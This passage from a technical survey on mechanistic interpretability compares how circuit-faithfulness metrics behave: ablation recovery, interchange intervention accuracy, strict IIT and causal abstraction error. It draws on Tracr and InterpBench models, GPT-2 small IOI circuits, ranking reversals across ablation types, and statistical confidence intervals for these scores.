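That claim depends partly on what "linear" means. Language models can arrange the days of the week in a circle, which Sutter and colleagues count as a non-linear representation. But a circle lies in a plane, and a linear map with two directions can swap the whole plane. The circular arrangement alone therefore does not require the kind of flexible map that succeeds on random networks.

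*When Do Learned Blocks Preserve Causal Meaning?* (2026) separates two requirements, that the network and the algorithm agree under corresponding interventions and that each variable has its own part of the network. Even perfect agreement does not establish where the network keeps each variable or that each has its own part.

Restricting the map to rotations rules out the trivial result for arbitrary functions but not inflated effects, which a single linear direction produced in both GPT-2 small and the larger comparison. Testing on new prompts does not rule them out either. The flexible maps in the Pythia experiment failed on new names, but the MLP direction in GPT-2 small kept its effect on unseen names and an unseen template. Tanyel and Ayvaz also found that cross-entropy DAS still exceeded the whole swap in all 13 cases on held-out IOI templates with two names. Unseen prompts can reveal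 that a map has memorised its training examples, but detecting a dormant pathway that works for every name requires a comparison with the whole activation.

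## Models built to contain a known circuit

Nobody knows for certain how GPT-2 small does IOI, so when two scores disagree about a circuit, researchers can't check either against the true mechanism. Some researchers have built models around a mechanism they chose in advance. Both scores can still mislead in these models. A network that passes every interchange test may depend on parts outside the intended circuit, and an intended circuit can lose much of its accuracy when researchers ablate everything else.

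### A compiled model with two correct circuits

Tracr is a compiler that turns a short program into the weights of a small transformer, without any training. One Tracr model, X-Proportion, takes a row of letters and at each position outputs the fraction of letters so far that are "x". For the row y, x, z, x, w, it outputs 0, 0.5, 0.333, 0.5 and 0.4.

The model has two layers with one attention head each, but the first head and the second MLP do nothing. The first MLP marks which letters are "x", and the second head averages those marks over all positions up to the current one. To do this, the head needs each letter's position, which it receives through a direct connection from the input. Miller and colleagues inspected the program and found that the head uses only the positions from that connection.

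Zero ablation of the connection destroys the information about position. If the head then spread its attention evenly over all five letters, the model would output 0.4 everywhere. Resample ablation takes the connection's value from another row, such as z, w, w, y, x. The positions are the same in both rows, so the head receives the same position information and the output does not change. The connection is therefore necessary under zero ablation but not under resample ablation.

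An interchange test would also miss the connection's role. Every source input has the same positions as the base input, so no swap can change what the head receives.

In *Towards Automated Circuit Discovery for Mechanistic Interpretability*, Conmy, Mavor-Parker and colleagues (2023) tested three automatic search methods on two Tracr models, X-Proportion and one that reverses a sequence. Each method ranks the parts of a model by importance and keeps those above a threshold. Lowering the threshold keeps more of the correct connections, but possibly some wrong ones too. A recovery curve plots the share of correct connections found against the share of wrong ones included. A perfect search finds all the correct connections before including any wrong ones.

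| Replacement used in the search | Connections counted as correct | Recovery curve |
|---|---|---|
| Values from another input | Those needed under zero ablation | Imperfect for all three methods |
| Values from another input | Those needed under resample ablation | Perfect for all three methods |
| Zeros | Those needed under zero ablation | Perfect for ACDC, the method that removes connections one by one |

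The first two rows come from Miller and colleagues. ACDC already tested connections, and they adapted the other two methods to do the same. The two rows differ only in the list of correct connections. When the search uses values from another input, the positional connection has no measured effect, just like the connections the model never uses. The search can't include it without also including those unused connections, so the curve falls short of perfect.

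Neither list is wrong, but researchers have to decide whether the task includes working out positions and then choose an ablation to match. *CircuitKIT* (2026), a software toolkit for circuit research, reports several checks instead of one score because changing the ablation can reverse the ranking of search methods.

### Training a network to follow a causal model

Most of a Tracr model's weights and activations are zero, which makes it a poor stand-in for a trained network. Interchange intervention training (IIT) produces models that are closer to ordinary trained networks. Geiger and colleagues introduced it in the same paper that named IIA. The researcher fixes a causal model and an alignment in advance, then trains the network to match the causal model's output under interchange interventions. If the loss reaches zero, the causal model is guaranteed to be a valid abstraction of the network.

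Gupta, Arcuschin and colleagues (2024), in *INTERPBENCH*, pointed out that this training never swaps the parts of the network that have no counterpart in the causal model. They added a penalty for those parts and called the result strict IIT. It uses three losses:

interchange loss = sum over pairs (b, s) of Loss[ H(b, V from s), N(b, P from s) ]

strictness loss = sum over pairs (b, s) of Loss[ y(b), N(b, U from s) ]

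behaviour loss = sum over inputs b of Loss[ y(b), N(b) ]

The first loss compares the causal model's answer H with the network's answer N after a swap, as in the formula for IIA. The second penalizes the network if swapping U, a part of the network aligned with no variable, changes its answer; y(b) is the correct answer for the base. The third rewards correct answers when nothing is swapped.

Strict IIA, the score that matches the strictness loss, is the percentage of swaps of unaligned parts that leave the output unchanged. During training, there can be a tradeoff between strict IIA and ordinary IIA. In short runs on four tasks, too little weight on the strictness loss lowered strict IIA, and too much lowered ordinary IIA.

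### Perfect IIA with an active remainder

Gupta and colleagues illustrate the problem with a causal model that computes 3x + 2 and a network in which only one of three units is aligned with it. Suppose, for example, the units hold 3x + 2, x and −x, and the network adds them. The base is x = 1 and the source is x = 4.

| Change | Units | Output | Output if the other units were inert |
|---|---|---|---|
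| None | 5, 1, −1 | 5 | 5 |
| Swap the aligned unit | 14, 1, −1 | 14 | 14 |
| Swap the second unit | 5, 4, −1 | 8 | 5 |
| Swap the second and third units | 5, 4, −4 | 5 | 5 |
| Set the second and third units to zero | 5, 0, 0 | 5 | 5 |

Swapping the aligned unit always gives the source's answer, so interchange intervention accuracy (IIA) is 100%. The second unit affects the output, but the third unit cancels its effect on every real input, and swapping the aligned unit leaves that cancellation intact. Ablating everything outside the circuit also misses the second unit's effect, because it removes the second and third units together.

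More generally, an interchange test never swaps the unaligned parts, so a high IIA doesn't imply that the remainder is inert.

Gupta and colleagues trained networks on 16 tasks taken from Tracr programs, such as removing repeated tokens or detecting spam keywords, with and without the strictness loss. All the networks reached 100% IIA. They then swapped one attention head or MLP at a time. In the networks trained without the strictness loss, swapping components outside the circuit often changed the answer. With the loss, the same swaps had almost no effect, and in 12 of the 16 tasks the largest effect rounded to zero.

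They also tried other interventions on the strictly trained networks, still changing one component at a time. The table gives the percentage of outputs that changed.

| Intervention | Median component in the circuit, by task | Largest effect of any component outside it |
|---|---|---|
| Swap with another input | 14–100% | 9% |
| Mean ablation | 14–79% | 9% |
| Zero ablation | 0–93% | 100% |

Zero ablation gives different results because the strictness loss allows a component outside the circuit to add a constant to the output, and zeroing the component removes that constant. The worst case was the task of tracking the balance of opening and closing tokens, where zeroing the median outside component changed 75% of outputs. Gupta and colleagues acknowledge that the intended circuits may not be entirely true, but note that many researchers consider zero ablation unreliable.

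### Intended circuits that do badly when run alone

The usual ablation test removes everything outside the circuit at once. Gupta and colleagues ran it on the same 16 strictly trained networks, measuring accuracy instead of the margin.

| Tasks | Mean ablation | Zero ablation |
|---|---|---|
| 14 classification tasks, range | 63–100% | 53–100% |
| 14 classification tasks, median | 90% | 89% |
| Balance of opening and closing tokens | 53% | 25% |
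| Fraction of letters that are "x" | 0% | 13% |

The last task is X-Proportion again, but in a trained network. Its accuracy is 0% partly because any output more than 0.05 from the original counts as wrong. With a tolerance of 0.1 the accuracy is 29%, and with 0.25 it is 84%. But the outputs are fractions between 0 and 1, so an error of 0.25 is still large.

These low scores are surprising, since the networks had reached 100% on both IIA and strict IIA. Gupta and colleagues suggest that ablating many components at once pushes the network into states it never normally reaches. The training method could also be responsible, because it swapped only one component outside the circuit at a time. Two of these components could have carried the same information, so that one compensated when the other was swapped.

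The researchers later changed the training to discourage such backups. The new version selects each outside component with 50% probability and swaps all the selected ones together. They used it to train 69 more models, which typically score above 99.9% on both IIA and strict IIA.

Swapping all the outside components together, with values taken from a single real input, could show which explanation is right for the original 16. Those values would at least be consistent with one another, so a large loss of accuracy would point to backups. Until that test is run, the results are a reason for caution about low ablation scores in ordinary models, because a circuit that its designers had fixed in advance, and that passed every test used in training, could still score only 63%.

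### A built IOI model beside GPT-2 small

One of the benchmark's models performs the IOI task. It has six layers with four heads each, and Gupta and colleagues trained it to follow a simplified version of the published circuit. The first step finds where the repeated name first occurred, an S-inhibition step copies that name, and a name mover step raises the logits of all the other names. The simplified circuit has no backup or negative heads, and each step occupies an entire layer.

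Gupta and colleagues also swapped single components in GPT-2 small, using 10,000 prompts, and counted wrong answers.

| | Built IOI model | GPT-2 small |
|---|---|---|
| Median component in the circuit | 99% | 1.4% |
| Median component outside it | 0% | 0.8% |

In the built model, no component outside the circuit changed more than 0.1% of answers. In GPT-2 small, some components outside the circuit had larger effects than some inside it. This comparison leaves out the first MLP, which changed 99.9% of answers but which Wang and colleagues had not studied.

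The 0.8% probably overstates the effect of a typical component outside the circuit, because the measure counts every wrong answer after a swap, and GPT-2 small already scores the wrong name above the right one on about 0.7% of prompts without a swap. The low figure for components in the circuit is more informative. Gupta and colleagues take it as a sign that GPT-2 small spreads the task over more components or has more redundancy, which fits the evidence on backup name movers.

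The built model therefore lacks the feature behind many of the disagreements in GPT-2 small. It was trained toward a target of 100% IIA, whereas Senthil Kumar measured 64.5% IIA for the S-inhibition variable in unmodified GPT-2 small.

The comparison also shows a weakness in strict IIA. If researchers swapped components outside the circuit one at a time in GPT-2 small, the answer would stay right about 99% of the time. But it would stay right nearly as often if they did the same with most components inside the circuit. In a model with this much redundancy, a useful check has to swap many outside components together.

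### Right and wrong accounts of ten simulated systems

Méloux, Pimentel and colleagues (2026), in *Validating Causal Abstraction Metrics on Simulated Complex Systems*, tested IIA against more than thirty other measures. They used ten simulated systems, each paired with a simpler account known to be valid, such as a simulated gas with the ideal gas law or a Tracr transformer with the program it runs. They also made invalid versions of the accounts, such as a sorting program with its comparison reversed. Measures based on interventions were best at separating valid from invalid accounts. Measures that compared only outputs, sensitivity to inputs or stored information were less reliable.

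Their own measure is the causal abstraction error, or CAE:

CAE = average over interventions of D[ H(V = v), N(P = p) ]

Here p is a state of the detailed system that corresponds to the value v in the simpler account, and D is the distance between the two outputs. An intervention can set several variables at once. Some interventions also add random noise to the parts of the system that the account leaves out. Under the account, this noise should not affect the output, so any change it causes adds to the error.

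In six harder cases, Méloux and colleagues tested incorrect explanations that give the right output under normal operation. They compared each one with a valid counterpart over 100 runs.

| Mistake in the account | IIA | CAE without the noise check | CAE with it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Omits a resource that can scale the output | Missed | Missed | Found |
| Omits a backup path | Missed | Missed | Found |
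| Gives an intermediate variable the wrong values | Missed | Found | Found |
| Makes the output depend on a side effect | Found | Found | Found |
| Has a wrong rule for values that never arise naturally | Found | Found | Found |
| Treats a real intermediate step as a side effect | Missed | Found | Found |

In the backup case, the system computes "m or (a xor b)", where "a xor b" is 1 only if a and b differ, but the account being tested is that the output equals m. In normal runs a and b are equal, so the output does equal m. An interchange on m leaves a and b equal, so it passes every time. Ablation would also miss the backup path through a and b if it set both to zero or copied both from another normal run. The path shows up only when a and b change independently.

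The third miss is less serious for neural networks, because a network can store a quantity on any scale, and an account that is wrong only about the scale may still describe the algorithm correctly. The system computes m = 2x and outputs m + 3, while the wrong account has m = 3x and outputs 2m/3 + 3. If the source is x = 4, m is 8 in the system and 12 in the account, but both output 11. IIA misses the difference because it copies each model's own value of m and doesn't compare the two values. CAE detects it because it sets m to the same number in both. If that number is 6, the system outputs 9 and the account outputs 7.

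IIA's miss in the last row is harder to explain. Swapping the intermediate step changes the system's output, but the account predicts no change, so IIA as usually defined should detect the mistake. The result may depend on how the study implemented IIA.

### The case for checking unmapped parts

The first two rows give the direct evidence for adding a check on unmapped parts, since CAE found those mistakes only with the check. The ten larger systems add little, because most of them have no unmapped parts for the check to alter. The study lists a logic circuit and a gene network as exceptions, but according to its own detailed description, the logic circuit has no such parts either.

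IIA tests whether certain parts carry a variable. A circuit also implies that the remaining parts don't matter, which IIA doesn't test. The evidence for this gap is narrow, but the reasoning is strong. Gupta and colleagues also found the gap in trained networks, where a second test detected what IIA had missed, even at 100%.

Choosing what to put into the unmapped parts is harder. Random noise can reveal a path that no real input would activate, like the one in the backup case. Such a path disproves the claim that the omitted parts cannot affect the output, but not a claim that only describes what happens on normal inputs. Noise can also create unnatural states, and in the fifth case it raised the error of the valid account and made the invalid one harder to detect. Swapping in values from real inputs is a fairer test of claims about normal behaviour, although it would miss some dormant paths.

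Passing either version of the check doesn't show that the alignment is trustworthy. Méloux and colleagues note that a sufficiently complex alignment could still pass, as unrestricted alignment maps do when tested with IIA.

The number of interventions needed is less of an obstacle. About 30 were enough to detect most of the invalid accounts, though rarer mistakes need proportionally more. Méloux and colleagues calculated that an account wrong on one input in 15 needs about 38 interventions for a 95% chance of detection. Their experiments on Tracr transformers of increasing size closely followed that prediction, so the number needed depended on how rare the mistake was and not on the complexity of the network.

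### From built models to language models

One counterexample is enough to prove that a network can have perfect IIA while parts outside the circuit remain active, so that conclusion also applies to language models. These experiments can't show how often this happens in language models. Unlike ordinary language model training, IIT trains a network directly on interchange tests and may encourage solutions that pass them while relying on other parts.

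Gupta and colleagues offer some evidence that their strictly trained networks are realistic. They ran an automatic circuit search on several kinds of model, ablated the parts it left out, and compared the remaining accuracy. The correlation with the results for ordinarily trained networks was 0.80 for the strictly trained networks and 0.57 for Tracr models. But all these networks are tiny and perform a single task, while a language model uses the same components for many tasks.

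They therefore suggest using the benchmark only to rule out methods, arguing that a method that fails on these easy models will not be faithful on large ones. This is mostly persuasive, but one of their own results may be an exception. A simple gradient-based search method did badly on the benchmark, possibly because training to 100% on both scores had left the gradients very small. The method might not fail in this way on a language model without that training.

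Researchers can also check the components outside a circuit directly in a trained language model. *The Emergence and Sparsification of a Syntactic Circuit* (2026) does so for a circuit that makes verbs agree with their subjects. In the layers and at the positions under study, the test replaced the activations of MLP neurons outside the circuit with their activations on another sentence. It used 192 sentences with 20 replacements each.

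The model's preference for the right verb form was 3.48 before the change. It rose to 3.68 when the other sentence's subject had the same number (singular or plural) and to 3.54 when it had the opposite number. If those neurons had carried much information about number, the opposite-number sentences should have lowered the preference sharply. The test left the attention heads and the MLPs at other positions running normally, so it doesn't rule out that they carry this information too.

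## Choosing between circuits of equal size

Two scores on different scales can still rank two circuits in the same order. Geng and colleagues tested how often two ablation-based scores ranked circuits in opposite orders. On IOI, this happened in about 4% of comparisons with the published circuit under resample ablation and 34% under mean ablation. The losses were usually small when both scores used the same kind of ablation.

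### Two scores for each circuit

Geng and colleagues started with published circuits for four language-model tasks, including IOI and Greater-Than. In Greater-Than, GPT-2 small should complete a phrase such as "The war lasted from 1732 to 17" with a number above 32. They also used ten InterpBench models, which were trained to contain known circuits.

They edited each circuit by replacing some of its parts, from a single one up to 75% of them, with the same number from elsewhere in the model. For IOI, this produced 180 edited circuits, each with 963 connections like the original, so differences in size can't explain differences in score.

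The first score was output similarity. The researchers ablated everything outside the circuit and measured the KL divergence between the circuit's output probabilities and the full model's on 100 prompts. A lower divergence meant a higher score. They did this separately with resample, mean and zero ablation.

The second score was answer agreement, the percentage of the circuit's answers that match the full model's. It always used resample ablation, with three replacement prompts for each of 100 new prompts, so every circuit gave 300 answers on IOI. For Greater-Than, any number above the starting year counted as correct.

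Geng and colleagues use answer agreement as the reference measure. They call a pair of circuits misranked if the one with lower answer agreement has higher output similarity.

Answer agreement, like IIA, counts answers and ignores the size of the margin, but it does not test a causal model. The experiment can therefore show how a threshold changes a ranking, but not how IIA would rank the same circuits. For example, Senthil Kumar's condensed and frozen IOI circuits have equal accuracy but differ by almost 20 percentage points in IIA.

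### How often the order reverses

The table gives the percentage of pairs misranked. The figures in brackets are the average loss in answer agreement, in percentage points, from choosing the circuit with the higher output similarity in those pairs.

| Pairs compared | Resample | Mean | Zero |
|---|---|---|---|
| IOI, published and edited | 4.4% (0.3) | 33.9% (6.6) | 3.9% (1.5) |
| IOI, two edited | 6.1% (2.8) | 24.7% (6.3) | 19.5% (15.0) |
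| Greater-Than, published and edited | 1.7% (0.3) | 1.7% (0.3) | 55.6% (26.2) |
| Greater-Than, two edited | 4.4% (1.2) | 6.2% (1.1) | 53.4% (25.5) |

Output similarity under zero ablation is no use for ranking the Greater-Than circuits. Of the 30 circuits with half their connections replaced, 26 scored higher than the published one, whereas choosing at random would misrank only about half the pairs. Those 30 circuits gave an acceptable year only 56% of the time on average, compared with 99.7% for the published circuit.

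On IOI under mean ablation, most disagreements between the two scores involve smaller edits. When 5% of the connections were different, the scores disagreed on 25 of the 30 edited circuits. When half or more were replaced, they never disagreed, presumably because the damage was obvious on either score.

Geng and colleagues also ranked the circuits by margin. Because the full model's margin is the same for every circuit on the same prompts, this gives the same ranking as plain ablation recovery, with higher recovery always counted as better. In comparisons of the published IOI circuit with its edited versions, the margin misranked 2% of pairs under resample ablation, 5% under mean ablation and 79% under zero ablation. Mean ablation was therefore much more of a problem for output similarity than for the margin, while zero ablation was much more of a problem for the margin.

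The ranking had a 79% error rate, so reversing it would have been better. One possible reason is that zero ablation makes the published circuit favour the wrong name. Edits that damage the circuit would then bring its margin back towards zero, which counts as an improvement.

### Circuits from automatic searches

Researchers usually choose between circuits that a search method has found, not between random edits. Geng and colleagues therefore ran four automatic methods 30 times per task, with 100 prompts per run, and extracted circuits of the same size as the published ones. Under resample ablation, output similarity misranked 13.2% to 24.4% of pairs on the four language-model tasks, depending on the method. The average loss among misranked pairs was only 0.9 to 2.0 percentage points.

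The next table pools the same four tasks and compares all misranked pairs with those where choosing the wrong circuit lowers answer agreement by at least five percentage points.

| Ablation | Edited circuits, all | Edited, 5+ points | Discovered circuits, all | Discovered, 5+ points |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Resample | 5.7% | 0.7% | 18.0% | 0.7% |
| Mean | 15.5% | 5.9% | 27.6% | 2.6% |
| Zero | 32.1% | 21.0% | 41.2% | 9.5% |

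Misranking is more common among discovered circuits partly because they are closer in quality. On Greater-Than, for example, three of the four methods averaged more than 98% on the yardstick. A researcher who used resample ablation to choose between two such circuits would often pick the worse one, but it would rarely be much worse.

Some of these small losses are probably noise. In the eight misranked pairs that involve the published IOI circuit under resample ablation, the average loss is one answer in 300, the smallest difference possible, so each loss is a single answer. Even a loss of three answers could be chance, because when two equally good circuits differ on three answers, all three favor the same circuit about a quarter of the time.

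*Mechanistic Interpretability as Statistical Estimation* reports that KL divergence and answer disagreement are highly correlated in all its experiments. This does not necessarily contradict the result above, because two scores can correlate strongly over a wide range of circuits and still disagree about near-ties. The correlation may also not hold between datasets. In the paper's results for IOI in GPT-2 small, switching from one way of resampling the data to another lowered average disagreement from 11% to 3% but raised average divergence nearly fortyfold.

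### Context distortion

Geng and colleagues attribute misranking to what they call context distortion. Ablating the rest of the model changes the inputs to the components inside the circuit, so those components may behave differently than in the full model. For example, if zero ablation removes an offset that a head in the better circuit needs, a worse circuit without that head could score higher.

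To test this, they selected 100 pairs of circuits from the automatic searches, including some pairs with a published circuit. The circuits in each pair differed by at least 0.5 percentage points in answer agreement, and output similarity misranked them on both sets of prompts. Half the pairs came from resample ablation and a quarter each from mean and zero ablation.

The researchers grouped the ablated connections by the component that receives them. They restored some groups to their values from the full model's run on the same prompt and left the others ablated. For each pair, they tried up to ten random selections at each of five levels, from 80% of the groups down to 5%. A selection succeeded if the circuit with higher answer agreement now also had higher output similarity, first on the prompts used for the search and then on the other set.

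At least one selection succeeded in 96 of the 100 cases. In 60 of them, restoring about 5% of the groups was enough, typically a single group with 17 connections. The circuits did not change, so the ranking depends on what the ablated connections carry.

The 96% is less impressive because each case had up to 50 chances. If each attempt had a 10% chance of reversing the order and the attempts were independent, at least one would succeed 99.5% of the time. The second set of prompts guards against a selection that works only on the first set, but not against one that helps the desired circuit on both by chance. Geng and colleagues ran no matched random controls. A useful control would apply the same search to correctly ranked pairs and count how often it makes the ranking wrong. If it did so just as often, the experiment would show that rankings are easy to reverse, but not that restoring the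 context corrects them.

Restored connections can also carry information that the circuit can't compute. With 80% of the groups restored, both circuits have access to much of the full model's signal, so the comparison is no longer between two isolated circuits. Geng and colleagues therefore present restoration as a diagnostic, not a new score.

*Addressing divergent representations from causal interventions on neural networks* (2025) also supports the idea that interventions can put a network into unusual states. It gives a geometric example in which natural activations lie within a circle of radius 1, and two of them are (0.9, 0) and (0, 0.9). Combining the first coordinate of the first with the second coordinate of the second gives (0.9, 0.9), which is outside the circle. The paper also found activations outside their natural range after interchange interventions that swap a learned subspace,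 so the problem can affect IIA too. An unusual state doesn't necessarily change the conclusion, so *Right Answer, Wrong Mechanism* (2026) tests methods for detecting which departures are harmful, using cases where the right answer is known.

### The yardstick is an ablation score too

The researchers measured answer agreement with the rest of the model ablated, so it has the same weakness as the score it is meant to check. This matters most for the comparison under resample ablation, where both scores place the circuit in the same kind of altered context and differ mainly in the prompts and in what they count. Context distortion may affect the two circuits differently, but it can't by itself explain why the first circuit does better on one score and the second on the other. The threshold and sampling noise are simpler explanations, and they fit the small losses.

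Under mean and zero ablation, the scores also use different contexts. A single circuit's score was already known to depend on the type of ablation, and the reversals in ranking show that which circuit scores best often depends on it too. They don't establish that resample ablation gives the right ranking. If the researchers had measured answer agreement under zero ablation, some of the circuits that ranked higher might have ranked lower.

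Some independent evidence supports using answer agreement to judge circuits. The known circuits in the InterpBench models reached 97% to 100% agreement, and circuits generally scored lower as the edits grew. But the published circuit for completing Python documentation agreed with its model on only 34% of answers, and three of the four search methods found circuits that did slightly better on average. On that task, beating the published circuit is weak evidence that a circuit is correct. Geng and colleagues acknowledge that a circuit can reproduce the model's answers without using its mechanism.

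The argument is strongest for large losses under zero ablation. A circuit that gets Greater-Than right about half the time under resample ablation can't be a good account of a model that nearly always gets it right, unless resample ablation itself causes the failures. That seems unlikely, because the published circuit scores 99.7% under the same test. The results are a good reason to check a ranking under more than one ablation, but they are weaker evidence that context distortion explains ordinary misranking.

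### An interval for 200 interchange tests

Sampling noise affects the scores as well as the rankings. Asiaee's statistical method shows how far a measured IIA or recovery may be from its true average. For any score between 0 and 1, Hoeffding's inequality gives a confidence interval with half-width

h = √( ln(2/δ) / (2n) )

Here n is the number of independent tests and δ is the accepted chance that the interval does not contain the true value. For Senthil Kumar's IIA of 64.5% in unmodified GPT-2 small, with n = 200 and δ = 0.05, h = √(3.69/400) = 0.096, so the 95% interval is 54.9% to 74.1%.

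This formula gives a conservative interval because it makes no assumption about how much the results vary. Each interchange test either passes or fails, so an exact binomial interval, which is narrower, also applies. Both require the researcher to fix the number of pairs in advance. If the researcher checks the results along the way and stops when they look good, the interval has to be wider. Asiaee's simplest solution divides δ among all possible stopping points, assigning 6δ/(π²n²) to a stop after n tests.

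| Method | When it applies | 95% interval for 64.5% |
|---|---|---|
| Exact binomial | Pass-or-fail tests, fixed number | 57–71% |
| Hoeffding | Any score from 0 to 1, fixed number | 55–74% |
| Hoeffding with repeated checks | Researcher may stop at any time | 45–84% |

Choosing the best of many circuits also requires a correction. With 30 circuits, dividing δ by 30 raises the Hoeffding half-width from 9.6 to 13.3 percentage points. For a single circuit, reducing the half-width to five points takes 738 pairs.

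Noise can't explain the difference in IIA between the condensed circuit and the unmodified model. The condensed circuit's IIA is 93%, with an exact interval of about 89% to 96%. But the frozen circuit's interval, 67% to 79%, overlaps the unmodified model's.

A paired comparison could show whether the frozen circuit and the unmodified model differ. Asiaee recommends testing both circuits on the same inputs and interventions and analysing the difference on each. Out of 200 pairs, the frozen circuit passes 18 more than the unmodified model. If the results differ on those 18 pairs alone, chance is a very unlikely explanation. If they differ on 86 pairs, 52 in favour of the frozen circuit and 34 against, the result is borderline. The overall percentages are the same in both cases, so a paper would need to report how many pairs changed in each direction.

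### Noise in ablation recovery

The uncertainty in recovery depends on how much the margin varies between prompts. If a circuit's margins have a standard deviation of 1.45, as the full model's accuracy on IOI implies, 200 prompts determine the average margin to within about 0.20. That is roughly six percentage points of recovery, treating the full model's average of 3.56 as known. IIA from 200 pairs has an uncertainty of about seven points, so the two scores are similarly precise at this sample size. Noise of that size would rarely produce a gap of 20 points, although a gap between the two scores also reflects their different scales.

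Asiaee measured recovery for IOI circuits of 3 to 13 heads by restoring their activations on corrupted prompts. All the circuits recovered between 95.9% and 97.2%. With 2,000 tests, the Hoeffding intervals, which allowed for repeated checks, extended about seven points either side and were too wide to distinguish any of the circuits.

A second method narrowed this to about half a point. It tests each possible value of the true average by placing imaginary bets against it. If the value is correct, the bets have at most a 5% chance of ever multiplying the starting stake by 20, so the method rules out any value for which they do. When results vary little, the bets rule out wrong values faster, which makes the intervals narrower. This method distinguished the 13-head circuit from the 7-head circuit but not from the 9-head or 11-head circuits.

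The improvement would be much smaller for an IIA of 64.5%, because pass-or-fail results vary almost as much as possible when the pass rate is near one half. Clipping also removes some of the variation in the recovery figures. The same guarantee does not apply to unclipped recoveries, which have no upper limit on single prompts.

All these intervals describe one fixed circuit, but an automatic search may find a different circuit on another sample of prompts. *Mechanistic Interpretability as Statistical Estimation* repeated the whole search on 100 resampled datasets. For IOI in GPT-2 small, pairs of circuits shared an average of 67% of the connections found in either. The circuits disagreed with the model's answers 11% of the time on average, with a standard deviation of 2.7 percentage points. Testing one circuit on more prompts would narrow its interval but not reduce this variation, so the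 paper recommends repeating the search and reporting how much both the connections and the score change.
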